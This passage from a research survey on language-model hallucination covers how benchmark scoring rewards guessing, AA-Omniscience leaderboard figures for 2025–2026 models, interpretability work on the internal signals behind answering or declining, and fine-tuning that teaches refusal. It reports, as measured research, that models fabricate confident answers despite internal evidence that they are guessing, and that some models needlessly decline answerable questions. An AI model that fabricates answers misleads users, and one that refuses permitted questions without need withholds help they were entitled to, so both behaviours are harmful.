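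Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a rater can easily recognise a conspiracy theory as false but is much less likely to know that a birthday is wrong by three months. Preference training could therefore remove the first kind of error while encouraging the second. Benchmark scoring and preference training could both encourage guessing, in which case new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

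Another worry is that telling a model to apply a confidence threshold won't by itself protect users if the model misjudges its own confidence, as the models that Wei and colleagues tested did. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answers that are right only half the time. Under a 75% rule, it will answer and lose an average of one point per question (0.5 − 0.5 × 3).

Under this scoring rule, an overconfident model at least loses points that it could keep by being better calibrated, whereas under accuracy scoring it loses nothing. Consistency also seems to be a signal that training could use, since the answers that those models repeated most consistently were more often right. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that current models already have behavioural calibration.

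Long responses are harder to score this way. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, but admit that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. A model writing a biography can also leave out a doubtful date without declining the whole request, and SimpleQA has no grade for such a partial omission. Models that are cautious on short questions may also still hallucinate in longer exchanges. In the long conversations of HalluHard, Fan and colleagues measured an average hallucination rate of 76% for GPT-5 mini, with rates above 90% on research questions and medical guidelines. For GPT-5, reasoning lowered the average only from 72% to 65%.

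### How much do leaderboards affect training?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that accuracy leaderboards lead developers to train models that guess. Kalai and colleagues infer this from incentives. A direct test would have two teams start from the same base model, one selecting versions by accuracy and the other by a score that penalises wrong answers, and then compare how often the resulting models fabricate. Comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini doesn't test this, because OpenAI made both while accuracy scores dominated the leaderboards.

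That pair of models fits poorly with the strong form of the claim that accuracy scoring causes guessing. OpenAI cut the error rate from 75% to 26% without waiting for the benchmarks to change, and lost two points of accuracy. In 2024, two of the Claude 3 models declined about 75% of SimpleQA questions while GPT-4o declined 1%, although Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same public leaderboards. Shared incentives can't explain this difference, so each company's own choices in post-training must matter a great deal.

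A more modest version of the claim still holds. Accuracy scoring makes caution look slightly worse than it is, and some teams will accept a score a point or two lower for a more cautious model, while others won't. Later papers sometimes treat the stronger version as settled. Jung and Gonen, for instance, cite Kalai and colleagues for a close connection between hallucination and training that encourages models to answer when uncertain. Jung and Gonen's own experiments show that models often accept invented names, but they don't vary the training that might be responsible.

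### Changes in grading since 2025

Tests of factual knowledge increasingly count wrong answers separately from refusals. SimpleQA Verified ranks models by F-score. AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 0.5. Kalai and colleagues proposed using several such confidence thresholds and stating them in the prompt, which neither test does.

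They also think new factual tests won't be enough. A model that declined more might rise a few places on one hallucination benchmark but fall on many tests that give refusals no credit. They want penalties added to the mainstream tests, including those for programming and mathematics. So far there is little sign that the benchmarks they surveyed have made this change. In March 2026 Kalai was still teaching it as a problem to solve. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on his MIT lecture, lists the incentives created by evaluations and ways to correct them as two of the lecture's three topics.

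## AA-Omniscience: refusals and errors among models of 2025 and 2026

AA-Omniscience extends the comparison to newer models. Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025 with results for 36 models, and by March 2026 its public leaderboard listed over 200 models and settings. In the year after its launch, the best models' accuracy rose from 39% to about two thirds, so the leaderboard also shows how refusals and errors change as models learn more.

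### Questions, instruction and grading

The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative documents, and they are meant to test facts that only an expert would know. Examples include the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the name of the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law. GPT-5 also revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or that tested trivia about a document, such as the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

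Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Error rates on it are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. The benchmark doesn't measure how often each fact appears in training text, so this report again has to use difficulty as a proxy for rarity.

The models have no search engine or other tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and to be clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It doesn't specify how much better, so a model could reasonably decline whenever it is less than 90% sure, although the scoring makes an answer worthwhile at anything above 50%.

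A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Hedged guesses are penalized less than on SimpleQA. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the response is that it isn't aware who did, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the response counts as not attempted. A similarly hedged response that named only Goldman would presumably avoid the penalty too, so the errors that AA-Omniscience counts are mostly confident ones.

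The grader also puts every kind of refusal into one category. Declining a question about a pathogen for safety reasons therefore lowers a model's hallucination rate just as admitting ignorance would.

### The two scores

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions not attempted. Then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

AA hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

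The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the percentage of all questions answered wrongly. Any two of accuracy, net score and AA rate are therefore enough to calculate the third, which helps because the leaderboard's written summaries list only the top three models on each measure. Because the published values are rounded, a calculated AA rate can be off by about four percentage points.

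### The results of November 2025

The next table shows four models at launch. Jackson and colleagues published the accuracies and AA rates, as well as the net score of Claude 4.1 Opus. The other figures follow from the formulas. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Wrong | Net score | AA hallucination rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
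| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | just above 0 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |

Of the 36 models, only Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered more questions correctly. Per hundred questions, it gave 3 fewer correct answers than GPT-5 but about 18 fewer wrong ones.

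Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA rate, less than a third of GPT-5's. (Jackson and colleagues gave it as both 28% and 26% in their launch announcement, and as 26% in the paper.) But when Haiku answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. It fabricated less because it answered less, and it gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o differed in much the same way on HalluLens.

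Among models with public weights, the larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower AA rates. Llama-3.1-405B had a rate of 51%, one of the lowest when the benchmark launched, and its net score beat those of some versions of Kimi K2, a larger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It was also unusually reliable when it answered HalluLens questions. The two tests differ in subject matter, prompt and grader, so its tendency to avoid wrong answers probably comes from the model rather than from either test.

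No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. An average score can therefore hide a subject in which a usually dependable model often guesses wrong.

### The leaders through 2026

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with a net score of 13. Its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's. It declined hardly any questions, so its lead came from answering more of them correctly. The next table covers some of the leading models from March to November 2026. The last two rows come from a revised question set, so they can't be compared directly with the rows above.

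| Leaderboard | Model | Accuracy | Wrong | Net score | AA hallucination rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 16 | 90% | 42% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 33 | 50% | 29% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% | 39% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
| November, new set | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
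| November, new set | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

The two Gemini models are the most informative pair in the March leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly and its predecessor 55.9%, but the newer model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. If the two models know the same things, only about 4% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld would have been right. If it had refused the same number of questions at random, it would have lost over 10 correct answers per hundred questions instead of less than one.

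This closely resembles the comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, but with models that have more than twice as much knowledge. It has the same weakness, since the newer model may also have more knowledge. Still, Google cut wrong answers by nearly half with almost no loss of accuracy, which would be hard to do if the models had no usable signal of the gaps in their knowledge.

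OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April but came third on the net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It gave a right or wrong answer to about 94 of every hundred questions, with about 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

xAI moved a long way in the other direction. On the same Jackson and colleagues leaderboard, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest AA rate, 17%, where Grok 4 had started at 64%. Its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 20, which means its accuracy was at most about 32%, well below Grok 4's. The newer model apparently gave up a good many correct answers along with the wrong ones, or else knew less to begin with.

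In September, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 91 of every hundred questions, nearly as many as GPT-5.5's 94, but got 10 more right and 13 fewer wrong. Most of that improvement must come from extra knowledge rather than from declining more often, since Fable left only about three more questions per hundred unanswered or partly answered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 44 to 43 on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate models on Jackson and colleagues' September page, and the third had an accuracy of 65%, so Astra can have given at most about 21 wrong answers per hundred.

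Some published values need checking before use. The March page gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, against 48% at launch. With no wrong answers, its net score would equal its accuracy of about 36, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's leading score of 33. The page's list of accuracies also omits the model, so the zero is very probably missing data. Other scores have changed slightly. Grok 4's accuracy, for instance, was 39% at launch and 41% in March.

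### Accuracy with the same stored knowledge

In the March list, a single model's accuracy also varies with its reasoning setting. GPT-5 got 28% of the questions right with minimal reasoning, 37% with a little, and 41% at the high setting. Its stored facts don't change between settings, so the reasoning must have helped it recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found for facts from Wikipedia, or made it answer more often. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how many facts a model has stored.

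The list also includes the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models from HalluLens. Results there left it unclear whether Llama-3.3-70B had more knowledge than the older Llama-3.1-70B or only answered more questions. On AA-Omniscience, the older model is slightly ahead, with 19.4% against 17.9%. If the newer model had learned many more facts, it should have scored higher here, unless it reacted much more strongly to the instruction about not knowing. The result makes it more plausible that the two models have equal knowledge, which supports the estimate that about 30% of the newer model's extra answers on HalluLens were right.

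### The revised questions of October 2026

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy as models improved, as well as the 600 it had made public. It also corrected errors and ambiguities and added new questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, replaced Gemini as the grader. Most models score lower on the new set, though Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

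On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for the new set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A different draw of 3,000 questions could easily shift a score by a point or two, so the order of the two Claude models means little, but Carbon's six-point lead is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

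Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score implies that it gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right (between 65% and 73%, allowing for rounding). Carbon's AA rate was 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59% and fewer than 5 wrong answers per hundred.

Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. This difference might come entirely from where the two models' confidence thresholds lie, so it doesn't show that Carbon is better at detecting when it is likely to be wrong. Fable could match Carbon's results by withholding 27 more answers per hundred, provided that 17 of them were among its 22 wrong ones. That would take an AUROC of about 0.83, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues report for realistic factual questions, though near the top.

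Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest AA rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 48%. At that accuracy, it would have given roughly 2 wrong answers per hundred questions. Compared with Carbon, Argon avoided at most two or three wrong answers per hundred and gave at least 10 fewer right ones. If the two models have the same knowledge, Argon's extra caution is worthwhile only when a false answer does at least about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Argon may also have less knowledge, or decline more questions for safety reasons, and the published scores can't separate these possibilities.

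Safety refusals complicate the Claude rows in a different way. The leaderboard labels these rows "fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how a fallback worked for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 refused a question in tests by the firm Vals AI, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8. In another test, Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions. A fallback row can therefore combine the results of two models, and some questions that one model declined may appear as answers from the other.

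### Where the metrics mislead

A program that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero at launch and ranked fourth of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no model came close, since the highest refusal rate was 58%. By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, probably had. It had the lowest AA rate on the leaderboard, at 1%, and other models of that size got less than 7% of the questions right in March, so it presumably declined nearly everything. It can't have given more than about one wrong answer per hundred questions, so its net score was above −2, far better than GPT-5's −10 at launch. A user with an expert question would still learn more from GPT-5 if they could check the answer.

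The AA rate can also rise while a model gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its AA rate is 30/60, or 50%. Its successor gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and declines 15. The error rate when answering falls from 43% to 29%, but the AA rate rises to 25/40, or 62.5%. It rises because the successor knows more answers, which shrinks the denominator by a third, while wrong answers fall by only a sixth.

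Between Claude 4.1 Opus at launch and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, both tested on the original set, wrong answers fell from 31 to 24 per hundred questions, and the error rate when answering fell from 46% to 26%. Yet the AA rate rose from 48% to 73%. Someone reading only the AA rate would conclude that Anthropic's models had become much less trustworthy.

When they didn't have the right answer, Claude 4.1 Opus avoided giving a false one about half the time, and Fable only about a quarter of the time. A user who mostly asks about things that no model knows would therefore be worse off with Fable. Fable may give false answers more often because a model with wide knowledge has picked up fragments about almost every subject, so fewer questions are completely unfamiliar to it. Anthropic may equally have trained Fable to answer more freely.

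A model's fabrication rate on AA-Omniscience is a poor guide to how often it will fabricate when asked about something missing from a document, such as a clause that isn't in a contract. The analyst firm Signal65 asked models questions that the supplied documents could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of them, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can search a document for a missing fact, which it can't do with its own memory.

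The net score avoids the shrinking denominator, but its ranking depends on the deduction for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues deduct one point and suggest that a later version might deduct half a point. With a half-point deduction, Fable would score 57 and Carbon about 56, effectively a tie. With a three-point deduction, Fable would score 2 and Carbon 45. A lawyer looking for a lead to follow up might reasonably prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answer should prefer Carbon.

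In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the score and one minus the AA rate makes up 5%. This partly achieves what Kalai and colleagues wanted, because a mainstream score now penalises fabrication. For a model with GPT-5's results at launch, a guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a 71% chance of being right, compared with 50% for the net score.

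At high accuracy, however, this combination penalises correct answers. A model with roughly Fable's results (68 right, 22 wrong and 10 declined) earns 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.6 for its AA rate of 69%, or 8.4 in total. If it also answered the 10 declined questions correctly, its AA rate would rise to 100% because no refusals would be left, and its total would fall to 7.8.

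## What happens inside a model that answers instead of declining

Benchmark scores show which questions a model answered and which it declined, but not whether a model that fabricated an answer had any internal signal that it was guessing. If it did, better post-training might teach the model to decline when that signal appears. Otherwise, the only remedies would be more knowledge or indiscriminate caution. Researchers can look for such a signal by examining a network's internal state while it processes a question.

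### Reading and changing activations

A model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers called activations. The model's layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector for the prompt's last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

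The simplest way to read activations is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether a question has an answer. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features, and work out what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it.

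A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction d to a vector x,

x_new = x + αd

and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the feature can affect the answer. But a large α can push the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, so a dramatic result from a strong push is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily works.

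### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. They took many basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for several facts about each. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

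They then compared how often each feature was active on the two groups. Some features distinguished the groups for all four types of name, and those that did so best were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on a player called Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

A feature that only detected odd-looking names could also respond to made-up ones. To check for this, the team used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, which look as natural as any other titles. The unfamiliar-name feature was active more often on these titles, and the familiar-name feature less often. This makes it more likely that the features depend on what the model learned and not only on the style of a name.

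The steering experiments used 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, the assistant version of the 2-billion-parameter model declined some. Adding the unfamiliar-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and adding the familiar-name feature reduced refusals slightly. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

These pushes were about twice as large as the vectors they altered, so they don't show how much the feature matters in ordinary use. A second experiment gives better evidence of this. When the team edited the weights so that no part of the network could write in the unfamiliar-name direction, refusals became much rarer, so the assistant was evidently relying on that direction to decline.

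Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline. Post-training therefore seems to have attached refusals to a distinction that the base model already made. The feature for unfamiliar names also affects recall. When the team added it to a familiar name, the later attention heads that normally fetch facts about that name attended less to the name. A model that mistakes a known name for an unfamiliar one might therefore decline more often and also fail to recall facts it has stored.

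### A default refusal that familiarity suppresses

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines. They used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues that replaces a model's MLP sublayers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then maps which features activate or inhibit others on a given prompt.

Haiku completes the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", but when a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and declines to answer. The tracing suggests that declining is the assistant's default. A group of "can't answer" features is active on nearly any question to the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names add to its effect. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit this group, and the model answers "basketball".

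Some interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes produced a word such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked were far stronger than the features' normal activity, so the account probably covers only part of the mechanism.

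An experiment with Haiku suggests how a fabrication can start. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the features for known names and answers, and these inhibited the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined.

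In this case, the refusal depended on the name rather than on the fact in question. A model refuses by default when it has never seen a name, and it usually knows some facts about a very famous one. The risk of fabrication is greatest for names in between. This fits the HalluHard comparison, in which models fabricated more about little-known real artworks than about invented ones. But Karpathy is a single example, and nobody has measured how many fabrications begin this way.

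### Recognising a name without getting the facts right

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared recognition and correctness in four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories: Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to.

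Simple measures of how concentrated the activations were, taken before the model produced any answer, separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The separation was almost perfect in the smallest model, but that model was far less reliable on the facts. It answered correctly in all five samples for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model did so for 19. Models often identified someone correctly, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, but added an achievement he never had. The grading was harsh and also failed some answers that ran out of space, but a more lenient grader still passed only 6 athletes for the smallest model and 33 for the largest.

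In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented ones, the models refused only twice and hedged once. These models contain a nearly perfect signal that a name is obscure, so their low refusal rate can't come from an inability to tell famous names from obscure ones. Post-training evidently didn't connect that signal to refusal.

These results call for caution because the request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, and lower-league athletes are easy to tell apart from Lewandowski. A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, examines whether the nearly perfect scores reflect such an easy contrast and whether familiarity is a matter of degree. The scores are also only for telling familiar names from obscure ones. Among famous athletes, none of the measures consistently separated correct from incorrect answers across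 the models.

### The margin between answering and declining

The studies of names don't show which parts of a network make it answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They use "commit" for answering and "abstain" for declining.

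They compare two possible first tokens of the response. By collecting actual refusals, they compiled a list of 17 tokens that begin one, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The margin is then

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any declining token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which made the leading answering token about 26 times as likely as the leading declining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin at the first token matched whether the model answered or declined in its full response 97.6% of the time.

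The questions came from three datasets, 1,000 from each. The model must answer KUQ questions from memory, and the unanswerable ones concern things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. Each SQuAD 2.0 question comes with a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several steps of reasoning over documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of the necessary documents.

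The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUROC ranged from 0.64 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.91 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on MuSiQue. Models therefore respond to signs that a question has no answer.

Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with Qwen 3.5 9B at 11% and Gemma 3 4B at 41%. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment. They treat it as a failure of control because the model carries a signal that it should decline but answers anyway.

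The models made the opposite mistake just as often, leaning towards declining 29% of the answerable questions on average across the same tests. Qwen 3.5 9B, which rarely answered the unanswerable questions, leaned towards declining 45% of the answerable ones. As a group, these models have no bias towards answering. Requiring a higher margin before answering would replace one kind of mistake with the other, and reducing both requires a better signal.

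### Switching components on and off

To find the parts of the network that control the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave about 80 promising attention heads and MLP sublayers in each model a gate, a multiplier from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the gates twice more from those settings, once with added pressure to open them all and once with added pressure to close them all. Nearly half of the gates followed the pressure. The components whose gates did not follow it form what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which makes up 2% to 12% of a model's components.

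The circuit matters for the decision. Removing the components that the paper labels commitment-promoting cut the AUROC by 0.17 on average, while removing the same number of random components cut it by 0.07.

Adding up the components' contributions layer by layer shows when the decision to answer or decline forms. Through the first 80% of the layers, the running total is positive, which favors answering, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declines. On those questions, the total then drops sharply below zero. On the unanswerable questions that the model answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop that follows is too small to make it negative. This pattern is the basis for the paper's main claim that models build up an early push to answer and correct it late and insufficiently.

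The early layers favour answering, which is perhaps unsurprising because all but 17 tokens in the vocabulary count as answering. The drop in the late layers is more informative because it differs between the questions a model declines and the ones it answers.

The labels for the components are less reliable than this timing. Suppose a component adds nothing to the margin on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones. It helps the model decline when it should, but the gating procedure would keep it open and label it commitment-promoting because its contribution is higher on answerable questions. This may explain why removing the supposed commitment-promoting components switched 32% of responses from declining to answering and only 3% the other way, which the paper calls counterintuitive. Amplifying them up to threefold did increase answering, as the label implies, so the group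 probably contains both components that promote answering and components that promote declining.

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified components by factors of up to 1,000. Amplifying those that promote commitment removed nearly all refusals of answerable questions, but amplifying those that promote abstention left many unsupported answers. They infer that the push to decline is inherently weaker. But such extreme amplification could disrupt the network so severely that it produces almost any token, and nearly every token counts as an answer, so the test is biased towards that result.

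In the moderate version of the test, which is fairer, tripling the output of the components that promote abstention reduced unsupported answers from 30% to 20% but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 42%. A stricter threshold for answering would have roughly the same effect, and there is no sign that the model became better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

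### What a small classifier gains

Using the components' contributions separately worked better than amplifying the components. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components for half of the questions, then used it to decide whether the model should answer the other half. The share of correct decisions on that second half rose from 69% to 81%. A linear classifier achieved most of this gain. The margin adds all the contributions into one number, while a classifier can give more weight to the informative ones.

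The results differ greatly between datasets, which the average does not show. In the table, "before" means deciding by the sign of the margin. The rates of unsupported answers follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| | Declined an answerable question, before | After | Answered an unanswerable question, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 25% | 12% | 42% | 39% |
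| MuSiQue | 47% | 19% | 12% | 26% |
| Mean | 32% | 13% | 30% | 24% |

Most of the average improvement comes from questions the model no longer declines needlessly. Unsupported answers fell sharply on KUQ, barely changed on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled on MuSiQue. A stricter threshold could reduce unsupported answers but bring back some needless refusals. As tested, the classifier does not generally stop models from answering when they shouldn't.

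Most of the improvement comes from using the model's activations rather than from the specific circuit. HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole activation vectors, was right 79% of the time, only about two points less often than the circuit-based classifier. The choice of components still matters, because a classifier trained on an equal number of random ones did no better than the margin. The improvement also carries over to larger models. On two datasets not used to train the classifier, accuracy rose by an average of 6 points for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 35 billion.

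### Unanswerable questions and obscure facts

These results are hard to apply to obscure questions, mainly because obscure questions have answers and the unanswerable questions in KUQ do not. An answer to an unanswerable question also need not be a fabrication. In one of the paper's two case studies, the question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The 3-billion-parameter Llama replied that data sharing and patient engagement can. This counts as unsupported commitment because the dataset treats the question as an open research problem, but few readers would call it a hallucination. In the other case study, the question is which party's key figures returned to parliament after a Scottish election, and the supplied passage says that many of Labour's did not. Ministral replied that Labour's key figures did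 not return, which also counts as unsupported, although it nearly corrects the question's false premise.

The wording of a question may also reveal that it has no answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on SelfAware, a dataset similar to KUQ. It is one of the two datasets on which Nguyen and colleagues tried their classifier without retraining it. A classifier given only which words each question contained separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. Probes on the activations of five models reached 0.97 to 0.99, so much of their success could come from recognising philosophical or speculative questions. On real users' questions from Reddit, where the unanswerable ones rest on a false assumption, the probes reached only 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their classifier with one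 that uses only the wording, and its best results are on KUQ, where wording probably helps most.

Wagner also found that the signal for unanswerable questions hardly picks out the answerable questions that a model gets wrong, which are the ones that matter for fabrication. The probe scored wrongly answered questions almost the same as correctly answered ones, and both very differently from unanswerable ones. The training labels might have caused this, because they put right and wrong answers in the same group. So Wagner retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, and it still scored them much more like correctly answered questions than unanswerable ones.

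A question about a stranger's birthday looks answerable, so a model that is good at detecting unanswerable questions can fail to flag it and invent a date. A policy trained on answerability could make this worse, because it learns to answer every question that has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. When Nguyen and colleagues cut refusals of answerable KUQ questions from 24% to 7%, some of the new answers may therefore have been wrong. They note that their study does not cover incorrect answers to answerable questions.

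A different signal looks more promising for obscure facts. In Ferrando and colleagues' tests, a feature that is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" separated the smaller Gemma assistant's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Wagner trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct. They reached only about 0.6 in the two smallest models but 0.80 to 0.88 in the three with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The samples were small, and the best result had a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.94. SelfAware's answerable questions are also not specifically about rare facts.

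These models often contain usable evidence that an answer will be wrong, so it should be possible to target their refusals better without giving them new knowledge. Those refusals would still block many correct answers, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed for AUROC values in this range.

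## Training models to decline: refusal-aware fine-tuning and rewards for abstaining

If a model often has usable evidence that its answer will be wrong, a developer can try to train it to decline in those cases. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may train it to answer anyway. The developer gives the model questions paired with good answers and adjusts its weights until it reproduces the answers. The people who write the answers often know things the model doesn't. Pairing the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County" trains the model to name a place, even if nothing in the model favours that place over any other.

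### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how such examples affect PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first tested which facts the model knew by posing each question in ten different prompts and collecting 17 answers for each prompt, the most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts, and highly known if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts.

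They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and accuracy on the test questions fell as they did so. A simple equation describes most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. In the worst case, a copy trained for 50 passes on only unknown facts got 56% of the highly known test questions right, compared with 96% when the team stopped its training early.

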